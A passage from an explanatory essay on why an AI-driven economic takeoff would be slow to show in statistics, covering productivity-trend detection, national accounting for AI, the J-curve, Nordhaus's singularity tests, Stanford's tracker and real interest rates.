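Ord points out that the start of an S-curve, which later flattens, also looks exponential, because whatever eventually limits growth is too small to matter at first. A few years of data could therefore be consistent with an explosion, steady growth or a plateau. The evidence for hyperbolic growth is more convincing over very long periods. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that the population growth rate had been roughly proportional to the size of the population over about a million years.

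How long a change in the growth of AI capability takes to show also depends on the unit of measurement. Five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index meant roughly a doubling in task length, so linear growth on the index is exponential growth in task length. Anyone who reports that progress has become faster than exponential therefore has to specify the measure.

### The American slowdown and speed-up

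The trend in American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, has shifted several times since the 1960s. The slowdown of the 1970s and the speed-up of the 1990s can be used to test these calculations. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, compared what economists believed at the time with what the data showed later. Productivity grew by about 3% a year until the mid-1960s, by about 1.5% in the 1970s and by nearly 3% again in the late 1990s. The standard deviation of annual growth (s) was about as large as each shift (Δ), so the formula gives a wait of about four years.

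Forecasters took somewhat longer. In early 1970 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, put trend growth at 2.8% a year. It lowered the estimate to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. In 1977 the economist George Perry was still very optimistic about the trend. Academic economists did not begin to agree until the late 1970s that growth had slowed.

Economists now generally date the speed-up to the middle of the 1990s. The table gives trend estimates from the Council and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for Congress, using figures that Edge and colleagues collected. The last column gives productivity growth for 1996 alone, as the official statistics recorded it at each date.

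| Early in | CBO's trend | Council's trend | Growth in 1996, as then recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1998 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

It's hard to blame the forecasters, because the data they had in early 1997 showed that productivity growth had slowed. That year the economist Alan Blinder put the trend at 1.1%, in line with the previous 23 years. Within two years, revisions had more than tripled the recorded productivity growth for 1996. In late 1999, statisticians also changed how they measured output. This added about 0.4 points a year to GDP growth for 1987–1994, before the speed-up, and 0.2 points for 1995–1998, during it. So some of the jump in trend estimates in early 2000 came from the change of method.

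Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduced the forecasts of both periods well. Each year, the forecaster compares the latest growth figure with the old trend estimate and moves the estimate by 11.5% of the difference. After a permanent change in growth, the estimate reflects less than half of the change after five years and about 70% after ten. If something like gradual self-improvement added a percentage point to productivity growth from 2027, the rule would raise the official trend estimate by only about half a point by 2032. Forecasters would probably abandon the rule after a much larger change, and they would be right to, because a rise of three points is clear within a few years.

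The shifts weren't obvious even in hindsight. Edge and colleagues used a standard test to look for a single break in trend in the data from 1948 to 2003. For businesses outside farming, the p-value was about 10%, meaning that a series with no break would produce a result at least as strong about one time in ten. With farms included, the p-value was about 1%.

Slow recognition also changes how the economy behaves. When people in Edge and colleagues' model immediately recognise a permanent rise in productivity growth, they expect to be richer later, interest rates rise, and investment and employment fall sharply. If people learn about the rise gradually, they take it to be temporary, and investment and employment boom for years. The second pattern is closer to what happened in the late 1990s. A lasting acceleration that nobody has yet recognised would therefore cause an investment boom, which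 is part of the reason it could look very much like an ordinary one.

More recent research has found even longer delays. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, traced the CBO's estimates of underlying growth in total factor productivity. The CBO first estimated 1.2% for both 2008 and 2010, then in 2021 revised these figures to slightly below zero for 2008 and about 3% for 2010. The official figure for actual growth in 2010 had been close to 3% all along, but more than a decade later the CBO changed its view of how much of that growth was temporary.

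Goto and colleagues then estimated how fast the uncertainty about a year's trend shrinks. Revisions to that year's data reduce it, but data for later years reduce it more. After 12 more years, 36% of the original variance remains for total factor productivity and 26% for labour productivity, which leaves the margins of error at 60% and 51% of their original size. Estimates based only on the data available at the time also tended to show turning points late.

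Combining many economic series in one model may shorten the wait. *Following the Trend*, by Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella, reports that such a model can detect shifts in long-run growth promptly and reliably from real-time data. This is plausible because the series have different errors, some of which cancel out. If combining them halved the noise, the 16-year wait in the earlier example would fall to four years. But the model can't do much about a revision that affects all the series at once, such as a new definition of output.

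### The British Industrial Revolution

The change in Britain's growth path mattered far more. Some of the best economists of the time, including Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, thought prolonged growth was impossible, as the historian E. A. Wrigley explains on VoxEU. Their reasoning was sound for the economy they knew, in which food, wool, timber and the charcoal for smelting iron all came from a limited supply of land. Growth would eventually have to use worse land or work the existing land harder, and wages and profits would fall.

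Coal was already removing this limit. It supplied about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1560s, half by the early eighteenth century and more than 90% by the 1850s. Yet coal use per head grew steadily, doubling about every 50 years for three centuries. Coal was important because of its share of total energy and because the steam engine turned its heat into motion, so anyone watching for a sudden acceleration in coal use would have missed its importance. Wrigley writes on VoxEU that nobody fully appreciated the change until Karl Marx's generation.

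People at the time noticed what machines were doing in particular trades. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe how Ricardo first believed that machinery would help workers and later changed his mind, probably because of what happened in textiles. Cotton became one of the largest industries in Britain, but the real wages of cotton weavers did not rise for decades. Ricardo could see this without national statistics, but he had no comparable way to see the growth of the whole economy because nobody was measuring it.

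Later economists had to reconstruct Britain's growth, and their first attempts exaggerated its speed. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the standard estimates in 1962. Harley, in *Foundations of British Quantitative Economic History*, explains that they had little data for the eighteenth century. They used population for the main trend in farming and services, which together made up nearly three quarters of their index in 1700, and foreign trade for much of manufacturing. Their index speeds up in the 1740s because population grew faster, and again in the 1780s because of faster growth in trade.

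Growth accounts from the early 1980s, which still relied on Deane and Cole, showed an apparent takeoff. In these accounts, annual GDP growth rose from 1.1% between 1761 and 1800 to 2.7% between 1801 and 1830, and annual growth in total factor productivity rose from 0.2% to 1.3%. Harley (1982), in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, calculated that industry had grown about a third more slowly than earlier estimates implied. One older index had filled gaps in the data with the average growth of the industries it did cover, which gave cotton and iron about twice the weight they should have had.

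Modern estimates for the whole economy are lower still. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, puts GDP growth at 1.62% a year between 1800 and 1830 and total factor productivity growth at 0.19%, about a seventh of the earlier estimate. Estimated GDP growth rises from 0.85% in 1760–1780 to 1.48% in 1780–1800 and 2.36% in 1830–1856. Not every revision has been downward. In 2014 Crafts raised the estimates of industrial labour productivity growth, though not to their level before the 1980s. Crafts (2021) reviewed the research in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* and still found a gradual acceleration rather than a takeoff.

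It took about 150 years to establish even roughly how fast Britain had been growing in the 1820s. The lag is much longer than the American ones mainly because the British government, unlike modern ones, kept no national accounts. But the statistical problem remains even with the reconstructed data. Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, found that annual growth rates had 35 to 250 times the variance of the trend. When they estimated a smoothly changing trend, its growth rate had a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. By that method, none of the differences in trend growth over the whole period is statistically significant, including the change at the Industrial Revolution.

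Crafts and Mills got much clearer results by assuming that the trend was a series of straight lines with a few breaks. They estimated that GDP per person grew 0.27% a year from 1707 to 1822 (95% confidence interval 0.21% to 0.33%) and 1.03% a year afterwards (0.97% to 1.09%). But they chose the break dates by eye, starting from what historians had written, and then checked that nearby dates fitted less well. The narrow intervals depend on knowing when the trend changed, which nobody in 1822 could have known.

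Growth was slow to respond because the famous inventions affected only a small part of the economy. According to *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2002), steam added less than 0.01 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 1760 and 1830. James Watt invented his improved engine in 1769, but by one estimate British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower without it. Water power remained cheaper for most users for a long time. Britain had about 35,000 steam horsepower in 1800 and 160,000 in 1830. Even between 1830 and 1860, when companies were building railways across the country, steam contributed only 0.24 points a year.

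Electricity was only slightly quicker. Excitement about it began in the 1880s, but the main gain in American productivity came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had worked out how to redesign their factories around it.

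## How national accounts record AI that builds AI

Modern governments keep national accounts, which Britain lacked during the Industrial Revolution, but the American accounts have no separate category for AI. Highfill and Samuels therefore had to estimate its effects indirectly in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. An AI company's spending is spread over several categories, and some of its activity appears in none of them.

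GDP adds up what final buyers spend: households' consumption, businesses' investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. It leaves out intermediate inputs, which businesses use up to make other products, because the price of the final product already includes them. A baker's flour is an intermediate input, and the oven is an investment. The table applies these rules to an American AI company.

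| What the company does | How statisticians record it | What it adds to GDP at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Buys chips | Investment in equipment, and also an import if the chips come from abroad | Only the part made in the country |
| Builds a data centre | Investment in structures | Most of the cost |
| Pays researchers | Part of the cost of research, which counts as investment | The salaries |
| Uses its own AI to write code | Nothing for the AI's work, but its running costs count towards the value of the software | The running costs |
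| Sells model access to other firms | An intermediate input for the buyer | Nothing beyond the value of what the buyer sells |

### Following the money

Many AI companies rent their chips. If a company trains a model on Amazon's cloud, Amazon has invested in the servers and the AI company pays rent. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, explain that the rented computing also counts as investment if the AI company books the training as research. The same servers therefore add to recorded investment when Amazon buys them and again when the AI company trains on them. GDP normally counts investment this way, including both a new lathe and the machines a factory later builds with it. Carpinelli and colleagues also warn that statisticians may misclassify some AI servers as intermediate inputs, which would make investment figures too low.

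National accounts count spending on research, including researchers' salaries, as investment rather than a running cost because companies use the results for years. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles American GDP. A paper by three of its staff, *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), gives the example of a telecoms company that does $50 of AI research and then turns it into $50 of software, all in-house. BEA would record $100 of investment, and GDP would be $100 higher. In practice, BEA estimates research investment mainly from surveys of what companies spend.

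In another of their examples, a software firm pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. The $25 is an intermediate input, so GDP rises by only the $100 sale price, of which the AI company contributes $25 and the software firm $75. If the software firm had written the whole program itself and sold it for the same price, GDP would also have risen by $100. So selling more AI to businesses raises GDP only if those businesses, or the workers they no longer need, produce more.

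When an AI company uses its own model to write code, there is no sale to record. The accounts include the electricity and computing time in the cost of the software, but an outside customer would probably have paid more for the same work. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's new code, and none of that work appears in the accounts as AI output. This use of AI to build AI is the core feedback loop, and it is the part of the business that statisticians know least about.

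How soon AI services count towards GDP depends on who buys them. A consumer's ChatGPT subscription counts straight away. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that a large share of AI and computing services currently goes to final users, whereas Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, regard most AI output as an intermediate input. Carpinelli and colleagues know of no data on the split between final and intermediate use. They count rented computing for research as final use, which may explain some of the difference.

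Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a rack of AI servers costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. At those prices, a year's revenue from new data centres could match what they cost to build. GDP could rise by a similar amount within months if final users buy most of the services. If businesses buy them, GDP may hardly change until those businesses produce more. Some services bring in no revenue, and according to BEA's *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity*, statisticians do not consistently record what companies give away.

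### Why the building boom has added so little to GDP

In November 2026, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy to estimate what American GDP would have been without the data centres (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*). By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and the equipment inside them had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but GDP was only about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been. Including the stock market boom, which encourages people to spend more, brings the effect to about 0.6%.

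Imports account for almost all of the gap between 1.3% and 0.3%. GDP measures production inside the country, so statisticians subtract imports. If a company buys $100 million of servers from abroad, investment and imports both rise by $100 million and GDP does not change. Furman assumes that imports make up close to 90% of spending on computers, 80% on communications equipment and 10% on construction, or 75% overall. That leaves a quarter of the 1.3%, or about 0.3%.

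The imported servers train models just as well as American ones would. If the same chips had come from American factories, the direct contribution to GDP could have been up to four times as large. The total effect would have been smaller, since the factories would have had to hire people away from other work. A country's GDP figures therefore depend heavily on where its chips come from, which has little to do with how fast AI is improving.

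The 0.3% is the total after more than two years of building, not an addition to each year's growth. Ordinary variation of a point or two in annual growth would easily hide it. Furman left out any effect of AI on productivity, so a data centre running AI researchers adds no more to this estimate than an idle one that cost the same. He thinks AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

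Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported Furman's earlier calculation that American GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 without investment in information-processing equipment and software. But removing the investment without also removing the imports that supplied it exaggerates its contribution to growth. When Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted the imports, technology investment's contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 fell from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. Over the first nine months of that year, it averaged about a fifth of GDP growth.

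### Research valued at what it cost

Most in-house software and research is never sold, so it has no market price. Statisticians usually value it by adding up what it cost to make. This works reasonably well while costs and results move together, but AI can make them diverge.

| | Before AI | With AI, same amount of software | With AI, 50% more software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' pay | $80m | $30m | $45m |
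| Computing | $20m | $30m | $45m |
| Recorded investment | $100m | $60m | $90m |
| Software produced | 100 units | 100 units | 150 units |

In the middle column, the company gets the same software as before, and its recorded investment falls by 40%. In the last column, it gets 50% more software, but its recorded investment still falls by 10%.

Adjusting for prices could solve the problem in principle. A unit of software now costs 40% less, so a price index that fell by 40% would turn the last column's $90 million into $150 million at the old prices. But statisticians have no sale prices to build such an index from. If they used wages and the price of computing time instead, the index might not fall, and the company would appear to be investing less.

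In practice, AI companies are spending more on research each year, so their recorded investment is presumably rising, but it still doesn't show how much software the spending produces. If the company in the example kept spending $100 million with AI's help, it would get about 167 units of software, and recorded investment would be the same as before AI. If the value of research is defined as the cost of its inputs, there is no residual for growth accounting to measure. The gain appears only later, if a better model brings in more revenue or helps customers produce more, and by then nobody can trace it back to the research.

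Korinek and McKelvey tried to measure AI output directly. They estimated from electricity use and chip rental prices that American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 2.4-fold a year. They then adjusted for quality. The price per token (roughly a word fragment) of the cheapest model at a given level of performance had been falling about 35-fold a year, but answers were becoming 2.2 times as long each year, so the effective price fell about 16-fold a year. For training, they assumed that better algorithms tripled what a given amount of computing could achieve each year. Combining these adjustments with the growth in spending, they calculated that AI output grew about 24-fold a year, compared with 2.4-fold for spending.

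For comparison, official statisticians regard a quality-adjusted price fall of 20–30% a year as exceptional. If all the extra quality had passed into final products, American GDP growth would have been about 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey present this as an upper bound, and they don't claim the official GDP figures are far off today. People may use much cheaper AI for much less valuable questions. Korinek and McKelvey also assume that half of all computing goes to research and training, because companies don't publish the split. Their estimates, like estimates of algorithmic efficiency, can't show whether people or AI found the better algorithms.

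### The 2025 revision

Countries compile GDP under shared rules called the System of National Accounts. The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a new edition in March 2025, and Finance Middle East reports that it includes a standard definition of AI. The previous edition, from 2008, already counted research and software as investment. It also counted databases, but not the information in them, according to slides from IARNIW (2025), an Indian association of national-income researchers. The new edition counts data as an asset if a business uses it in production for more than a year.

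The AI residual mixes the benefits of better data with those of better algorithms. Once statisticians record data as capital, economists could begin to separate the two, at least for whole industries.

The IMF notes that the draft rules value data at market price only if it is for sale, and that companies produce most data for their own use. Statisticians would value this in-house data at what it cost to produce. Companies can now have AI write practice problems for the next model. If that replaces expensive human experts, recorded investment in data could fall even as the data improves.

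AI becomes an optional subcategory of computer software. In slides from November 2024, the IMF explained that countries could use it to separate AI programs from other software when useful. The subcategory won't include chips or data centres, and it won't show whether people or AI wrote the programs.

Most countries will not apply the new rules for several years. In *Strategy for Implementing 2025 SNA and BPM7*, Harper and Bese Goksu set a target of 2029–2030 and expect EU countries to start in 2029. Some countries have yet to adopt the 2008 edition. Most countries would therefore record a takeoff in the next two years under rules from 2008 or earlier.

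Some statistical offices are trying to fill the gap sooner. BEA director Arora (2026) promised in June to publish experimental figures on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year. Britain's Office for National Statistics still follows the 2008 rules but plans a separate account for AI, described in its *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*. Statistics Canada has been working since 2019 to estimate how much businesses invest in data.

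The switch could itself look like growth. The UN Statistics Division expects that recognizing data and adding up costs more consistently will affect GDP, possibly significantly. Under Harper and Bese Goksu's plan, countries would recalculate earlier years on the new basis. If a country did this badly, economists might mistake the change for faster growth. The American change of method in 1999 similarly inflated estimates of the productivity trend.

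### The productivity J-curve

A company that adopts AI has to retrain its staff, reorganise their work and perhaps redesign its products. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that such spending is often an investment that national accounts measure poorly. At first, statisticians count the hours that staff spend on these changes but not what those hours produce, so productivity growth looks too low. Later, the new ways of working increase output, and statisticians count this output but not the investment behind it, so productivity growth looks too high. A graph of the error dips and then rises, a bit like a J.

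Suppose that a firm's 100 workers make products worth $10 million a year, and the firm moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. Measured output falls to $9 million with the same staff, so measured productivity falls by 10%. But if the redesign is worth as much as those ten people would have produced, true output is still $10 million. The next year they return to their old jobs, everyone is 10% more productive, and the firm makes products worth $11 million. Measured productivity has risen by 22% in a year, more than twice the true gain.

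The dip can last much longer if AI keeps improving. Suppose a better model arrives after the first year, and the firm has 20 people work on adopting it instead of sending the ten people back. The other 80 are each 10% more productive than before and together make products worth $8.8 million, so measured productivity falls for a second year. In an early takeoff, many firms might be in this position at once, and the faster the models improved, the more time staff might spend adapting to them.

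In the 2018 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that counting hidden investment in software, computer hardware and research raised the level of total factor productivity by 11.3% at the end of 2004 and 15.9% at the end of 2017, so official figures understated growth between those dates by an average of about 0.3 percentage points a year. The effect of AI was still small, but growing.

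The J-curve can also become an excuse, because people can take a rise in productivity to mean that AI is working and a fall to mean that firms are investing in it. 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), interviewed economists on both sides for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Furman said that some firms had become less productive because they had hired many people to work out how to use AI, that perhaps 10% had already made large gains, and that most had barely begun to use it. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, calculated that total factor productivity had fallen in 2026 and saw no sign of an AI miracle.

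The J-curve predicts an early fall in measured productivity, but productivity would also fall if firms were wasting their money. A rise would be inconclusive too. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that the recent pickup in American productivity probably reflects causes older than generative AI. Better evidence would come from individual firms. If the J-curve explains the weak figures, firms that adopted AI early should recover first, and their records should show staff time going into retraining and reorganisation.

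There is also a limit to how much growth the J-curve can hide. Hiding 3 percentage points of growth in a single year would require hidden investment to rise by about 3% of GDP, which is more than the roughly 2.5% of GDP that Furman estimates America spends on all data centres and their equipment. Hiding that much growth every year for five years would require hidden investment to rise by roughly 15% of GDP, and firms could hardly divert that much work without anyone noticing.

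## What output, capital shares and interest rates would show

Official statistics mostly miss the AI that builds AI, but a large enough takeoff would still change the totals. Output would grow faster, more of the country's income would go to the owners of machines, and interest rates would probably rise. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, turned predictions like these into tests that economists can repeat as new data come in. He defined a singularity as the point at which economic growth exceeds 20% a year.

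### Growth that accelerates while innovation stays the same

The cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2012, but economic growth didn't speed up. Nordhaus's explanation is that people need food and other physical goods, and most production needs labour, energy and materials as well as computation. Cheaper computing can only transform growth if it can replace those other things.

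Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If firms use 1.25% more capital per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, the elasticity is 1.25. When the elasticity is above one, firms spend a growing share of their budgets on capital as it gets cheaper. When it is below one, that share shrinks, and growth ends up depending on the inputs that aren't improving.

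Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant amount of labour and capital whose quality improves by 10% every year. Capital here means information technology, and "labour" covers all other inputs. In this economy,

output growth = α(10% + k),

where α is the capital share (the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital) and k is the growth in the amount of capital. If α is a third and the amount of capital grows by 5% a year, output also grows by 5%. If α is 80% and the amount of capital grows by 15%, output grows by 20%. Technology improves by 10% a year in both cases.

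The capital share rises slowly because the elasticity of substitution is only modestly above one. Each 1% increase in quality-adjusted capital per worker raises capital's income relative to labour's by only 0.2%. Raising the capital share from a third to 80% would take about 33,000 times as much quality-adjusted capital per worker. In the simulation, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages are growing by 200% a year in year 80, even though workers by then receive a tiny share of total income.

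AI does no research in this model. Growth accelerates because the economy invests part of its output in more machines, which take over more of production. So even if all of Nordhaus's tests came out positive, they wouldn't show that AI was improving itself. In *Failed Singularity Model*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson also pointed out that growth accelerates "even though the rate of innovation never changes".

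### Nordhaus's tests

The model makes six predictions about what should happen as a singularity approaches. Nordhaus checked them against American data that ended between 2012 and 2014.

| Prediction | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and was slightly lower after 1990 | Negative |
| The capital share rises towards 100% | It rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
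| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages, at an increasing pace | They got 1.4% cheaper a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Capital, adjusted for quality, grows much faster than output | It grew more slowly than output in all three periods | Negative |
| Information capital takes over the capital stock | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% of private assets in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
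| Wage growth rises | Real wages grew 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in 1990–2000 and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

A seventh test was whether consumers spent a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices were falling fastest, which would shift the whole economy towards its fastest-improving industries. Over the full period from 1929 to 2012, spending tended to shift the other way. Nordhaus calculated that, for a group of industries with reliable data, this shift lowered consumption growth by up to 0.1 percentage points a year.

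He concluded that the singularity was not near. At recent rates, the capital share would reach 80% around 2100, and information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. Hanson counted four of the six predictions as failures but thought the paper set a good standard, and he asked readers whether any other simple model of a singularity fitted the data better.

Nordhaus considered rising productivity growth a weak sign because it could have many other causes. He thought the two share tests were probably the most useful, partly because they compare sums of money and so don't depend on official price indexes, which can miss improvements in quality. Only these two tests came out positive, but he warned that housing and measurement errors might explain much of the rise in the capital share.

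Nordhaus gets the date of 2100 by extending a straight line, which his own model doesn't support. At 0.47 percentage points a year, the capital share takes about 85 years to rise from 40% to 80%. In the model, with capital growing by 5% a year, the same rise would take about 60 years, and less if investment sped up. In a forum discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter objected that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and on strong assumptions about how technology changes. This is fair, but it's hard to see how he could have predicted an imminent explosion with better assumptions, since none of productivity, wages or capital goods prices was accelerating in the data.

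### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

Those data predate modern AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) repeats the exercise every month with twelve indicators. The lab launched it as the Takeoff Tracker in June 2026 and had renamed it the Transformation Tracker by July.

The lab kept Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, the capital share and information capital. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could rise at first, if firms installed a lot of capital before automation raised output much, and fall later as each unit of capital produced more and more. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise because he counted a better machine as more capital. The lab also left out direct estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, because they are hard to keep up to date, and productivity gains that official statistics miss, because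 it found no regular data on them. It lists both as Nordhaus's tests, but his 2015 paper has wages and the price of capital goods instead.

For each indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to data from about 1997 to 2019, allowing for the tendency of high years to follow other high years. It then simulates thousands of values for later years and compares the latest 12-month average with them. An average at or below the 20th percentile of the simulated values counts as contradictory evidence, and one between the 20th and 80th is neutral. An average from the 80th up to the 95th counts as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence.

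The lab centres the simulated values on where the trend stood in 2010 and doesn't extend the trend to the present. Suppose a share has risen by 0.2 percentage points a year since 1997, with random variation of about one point around its trend. By 2026 it would be 3.2 points above its 2010 level, far beyond the 95th percentile, and the tracker would show strong evidence even though the trend hadn't changed in almost 30 years. The lab chose this method deliberately because it regards a persistent trend as evidence in itself. That makes sense for anyone who thinks automation has been building up for decades, but it means that a strong reading may have nothing to do with recent AI.

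On 1 July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The strong ones were the capital share and the share of software and research in business assets. The lab describes both as continuing their historical upward trends. They closely match the two tests that Nordhaus found positive in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT was released.

Some of the other readings could be due to chance. If nothing had changed and there were no trends, each indicator would have a one-in-five chance of reaching the 80th percentile, so about two or three of the twelve would show mild or strong evidence. Six did, which is clearly more, but several of the indicators overlap and would tend to rise together. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) lists two strong, three mild and seven neutral readings for May. By July, the only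 change was in real interest rates, which moved from neutral to mild. The lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation on either date.

The economist Alex Imas was more optimistic about the productivity data. In March 2026 he wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a large upward revision showed signs of gains from AI. Four months later, the tracker rated productivity growth as neutral. Both could be right, since a modest gain from AI would fit easily within the normal variation in productivity growth. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* calls the economy-wide evidence early and mixed.

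### What an investment boom would also raise

The table compares the July readings with the likely effects of an ordinary investment boom, in which companies spend heavily on computers but AI contributes nothing to its own improvement.

| Indicator | July 2026 | Likely effect of an investment boom |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Higher, apart from spending on imports |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | Higher, because workers have more equipment |
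| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | Small |
| Real interest rate | Mild | Higher, because companies borrow more |
| Capital share | Strong | Probably higher, through profits |
| Capital share in the electronics supply chain | Neutral | Perhaps higher, through profits on chips |
| Highest capital share in any supply chain | Neutral | Perhaps higher, through profits |
| Information equipment as a share of all equipment | Mild | Higher |
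| Software as a share of software and research | Mild | Higher if companies favour software |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong | Higher unless spending on buildings and chips grows faster |
| Growth in energy use | Neutral | Higher |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Higher |

An investment boom could have produced all six of the mild and strong readings. Information equipment, for example, has only recently regained the share of equipment it had in the early 2000s, just after the dot-com boom. That boom left a great deal of computing equipment but did not lead to a singularity.

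Total factor productivity growth should distinguish better between the two explanations, because growth accounting already subtracts the contribution of extra capital. The result was neutral, which is only weak evidence against a takeoff because of the productivity J-curve and because a small change can take many years to confirm.

A less familiar indicator is a product's capital share, measured along its whole supply chain. When someone buys a phone, part of the price pays the manufacturer's workers, part goes to the owners of its factories, and the rest pays suppliers, who divide it in the same way. The capital share is the fraction of the price that goes to owners across all these stages. If the share for electronics reached 100%, machines would be making more machines without any paid human work. A boom could raise the share somewhat by making chip companies more profitable, but it couldn't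 bring it anywhere near 100%. The electronics share is flat or falling slightly, so there is no sign yet of a self-sustaining loop in physical production. A takeoff confined to software would hardly change the share, though, because writing better algorithms doesn't change who assembles the chips.

A fall in investment would be more revealing than any current reading. If companies stopped increasing their spending on data centres and productivity growth kept rising for years, an investment boom could no longer explain the rise, though the gradual spread of existing AI still could.

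### Why faster growth should raise interest rates

Most of these indicators record what has already happened. Interest rates also depend on what lenders expect, so they could rise years before growth does. The relevant rate is the real interest rate, meaning what lenders earn after inflation. It is fairly easy to observe where governments sell inflation-linked bonds.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using it to forecast the arrival of AI that would transform the economy. They start from a standard rule, which can be written as

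r = ρ + θg.

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption. The impatience term ρ measures how much people prefer to have money sooner, even if they expect to be no richer later. The constant θ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer.

Suppose ρ is 1% and θ is 1. The real interest rate is then 3% if expected growth is 2%, and 11% if expected growth is 10%. Someone who expects to be 10% richer next year values an extra dollar then about 9% less than a dollar now, and impatience lowers its value by roughly another 1%, so they will lend a dollar only if they get back about $1.11. If nearly everyone feels this way, people save less and borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

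Chow and colleagues note that estimates of θ usually fall between 0.5 and 5. The table shows why the exact value matters less for explosive growth than for a small increase.

| Expected growth | Real rate if θ = 0.5 | Real rate if θ = 1 | Real rate if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 6% | 11% |
| 10% | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% | 16% | 31% | 61% |

Expected extinction also raises interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they think humanity may not survive to next year. The rule adds the annual chance of extinction to ρ, so a 5% chance would raise a 3% interest rate to about 8%. A high real rate could therefore mean that investors expect either great wealth or extinction. But if people expect a disaster they will survive, they save more to prepare for it, and interest rates fall.

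Nobody has been able to test the extinction argument on a whole economy. In a January 2023 forum post, Chow and colleagues cite studies of individuals instead. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which usually shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show how much this would affect interest rates.

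The evidence on growth is better. In data from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, high real interest rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The forum post used this relationship to turn interest rates at the end of 2022 into growth forecasts. An American 10-year real rate of 1.6% implied growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, and a British rate of −0.2% implied 0.7%. The years in the data overlap and the four economies move together, so the graph has far fewer independent observations than points. The later paper adds professional forecasts from 89 countries and finds that real rates rise when expected growth does. But none of these countries has ever expected growth of 10% or 30%, so applying the relationship to a takeoff means extrapolating a long way.

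Chow and colleagues acknowledge that, in theory, interest rates might not rise if AI kept inventing desirable new products, since an extra dollar would then remain valuable to rich people. Rates also might not rise if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours.

### How much a low interest rate rules out

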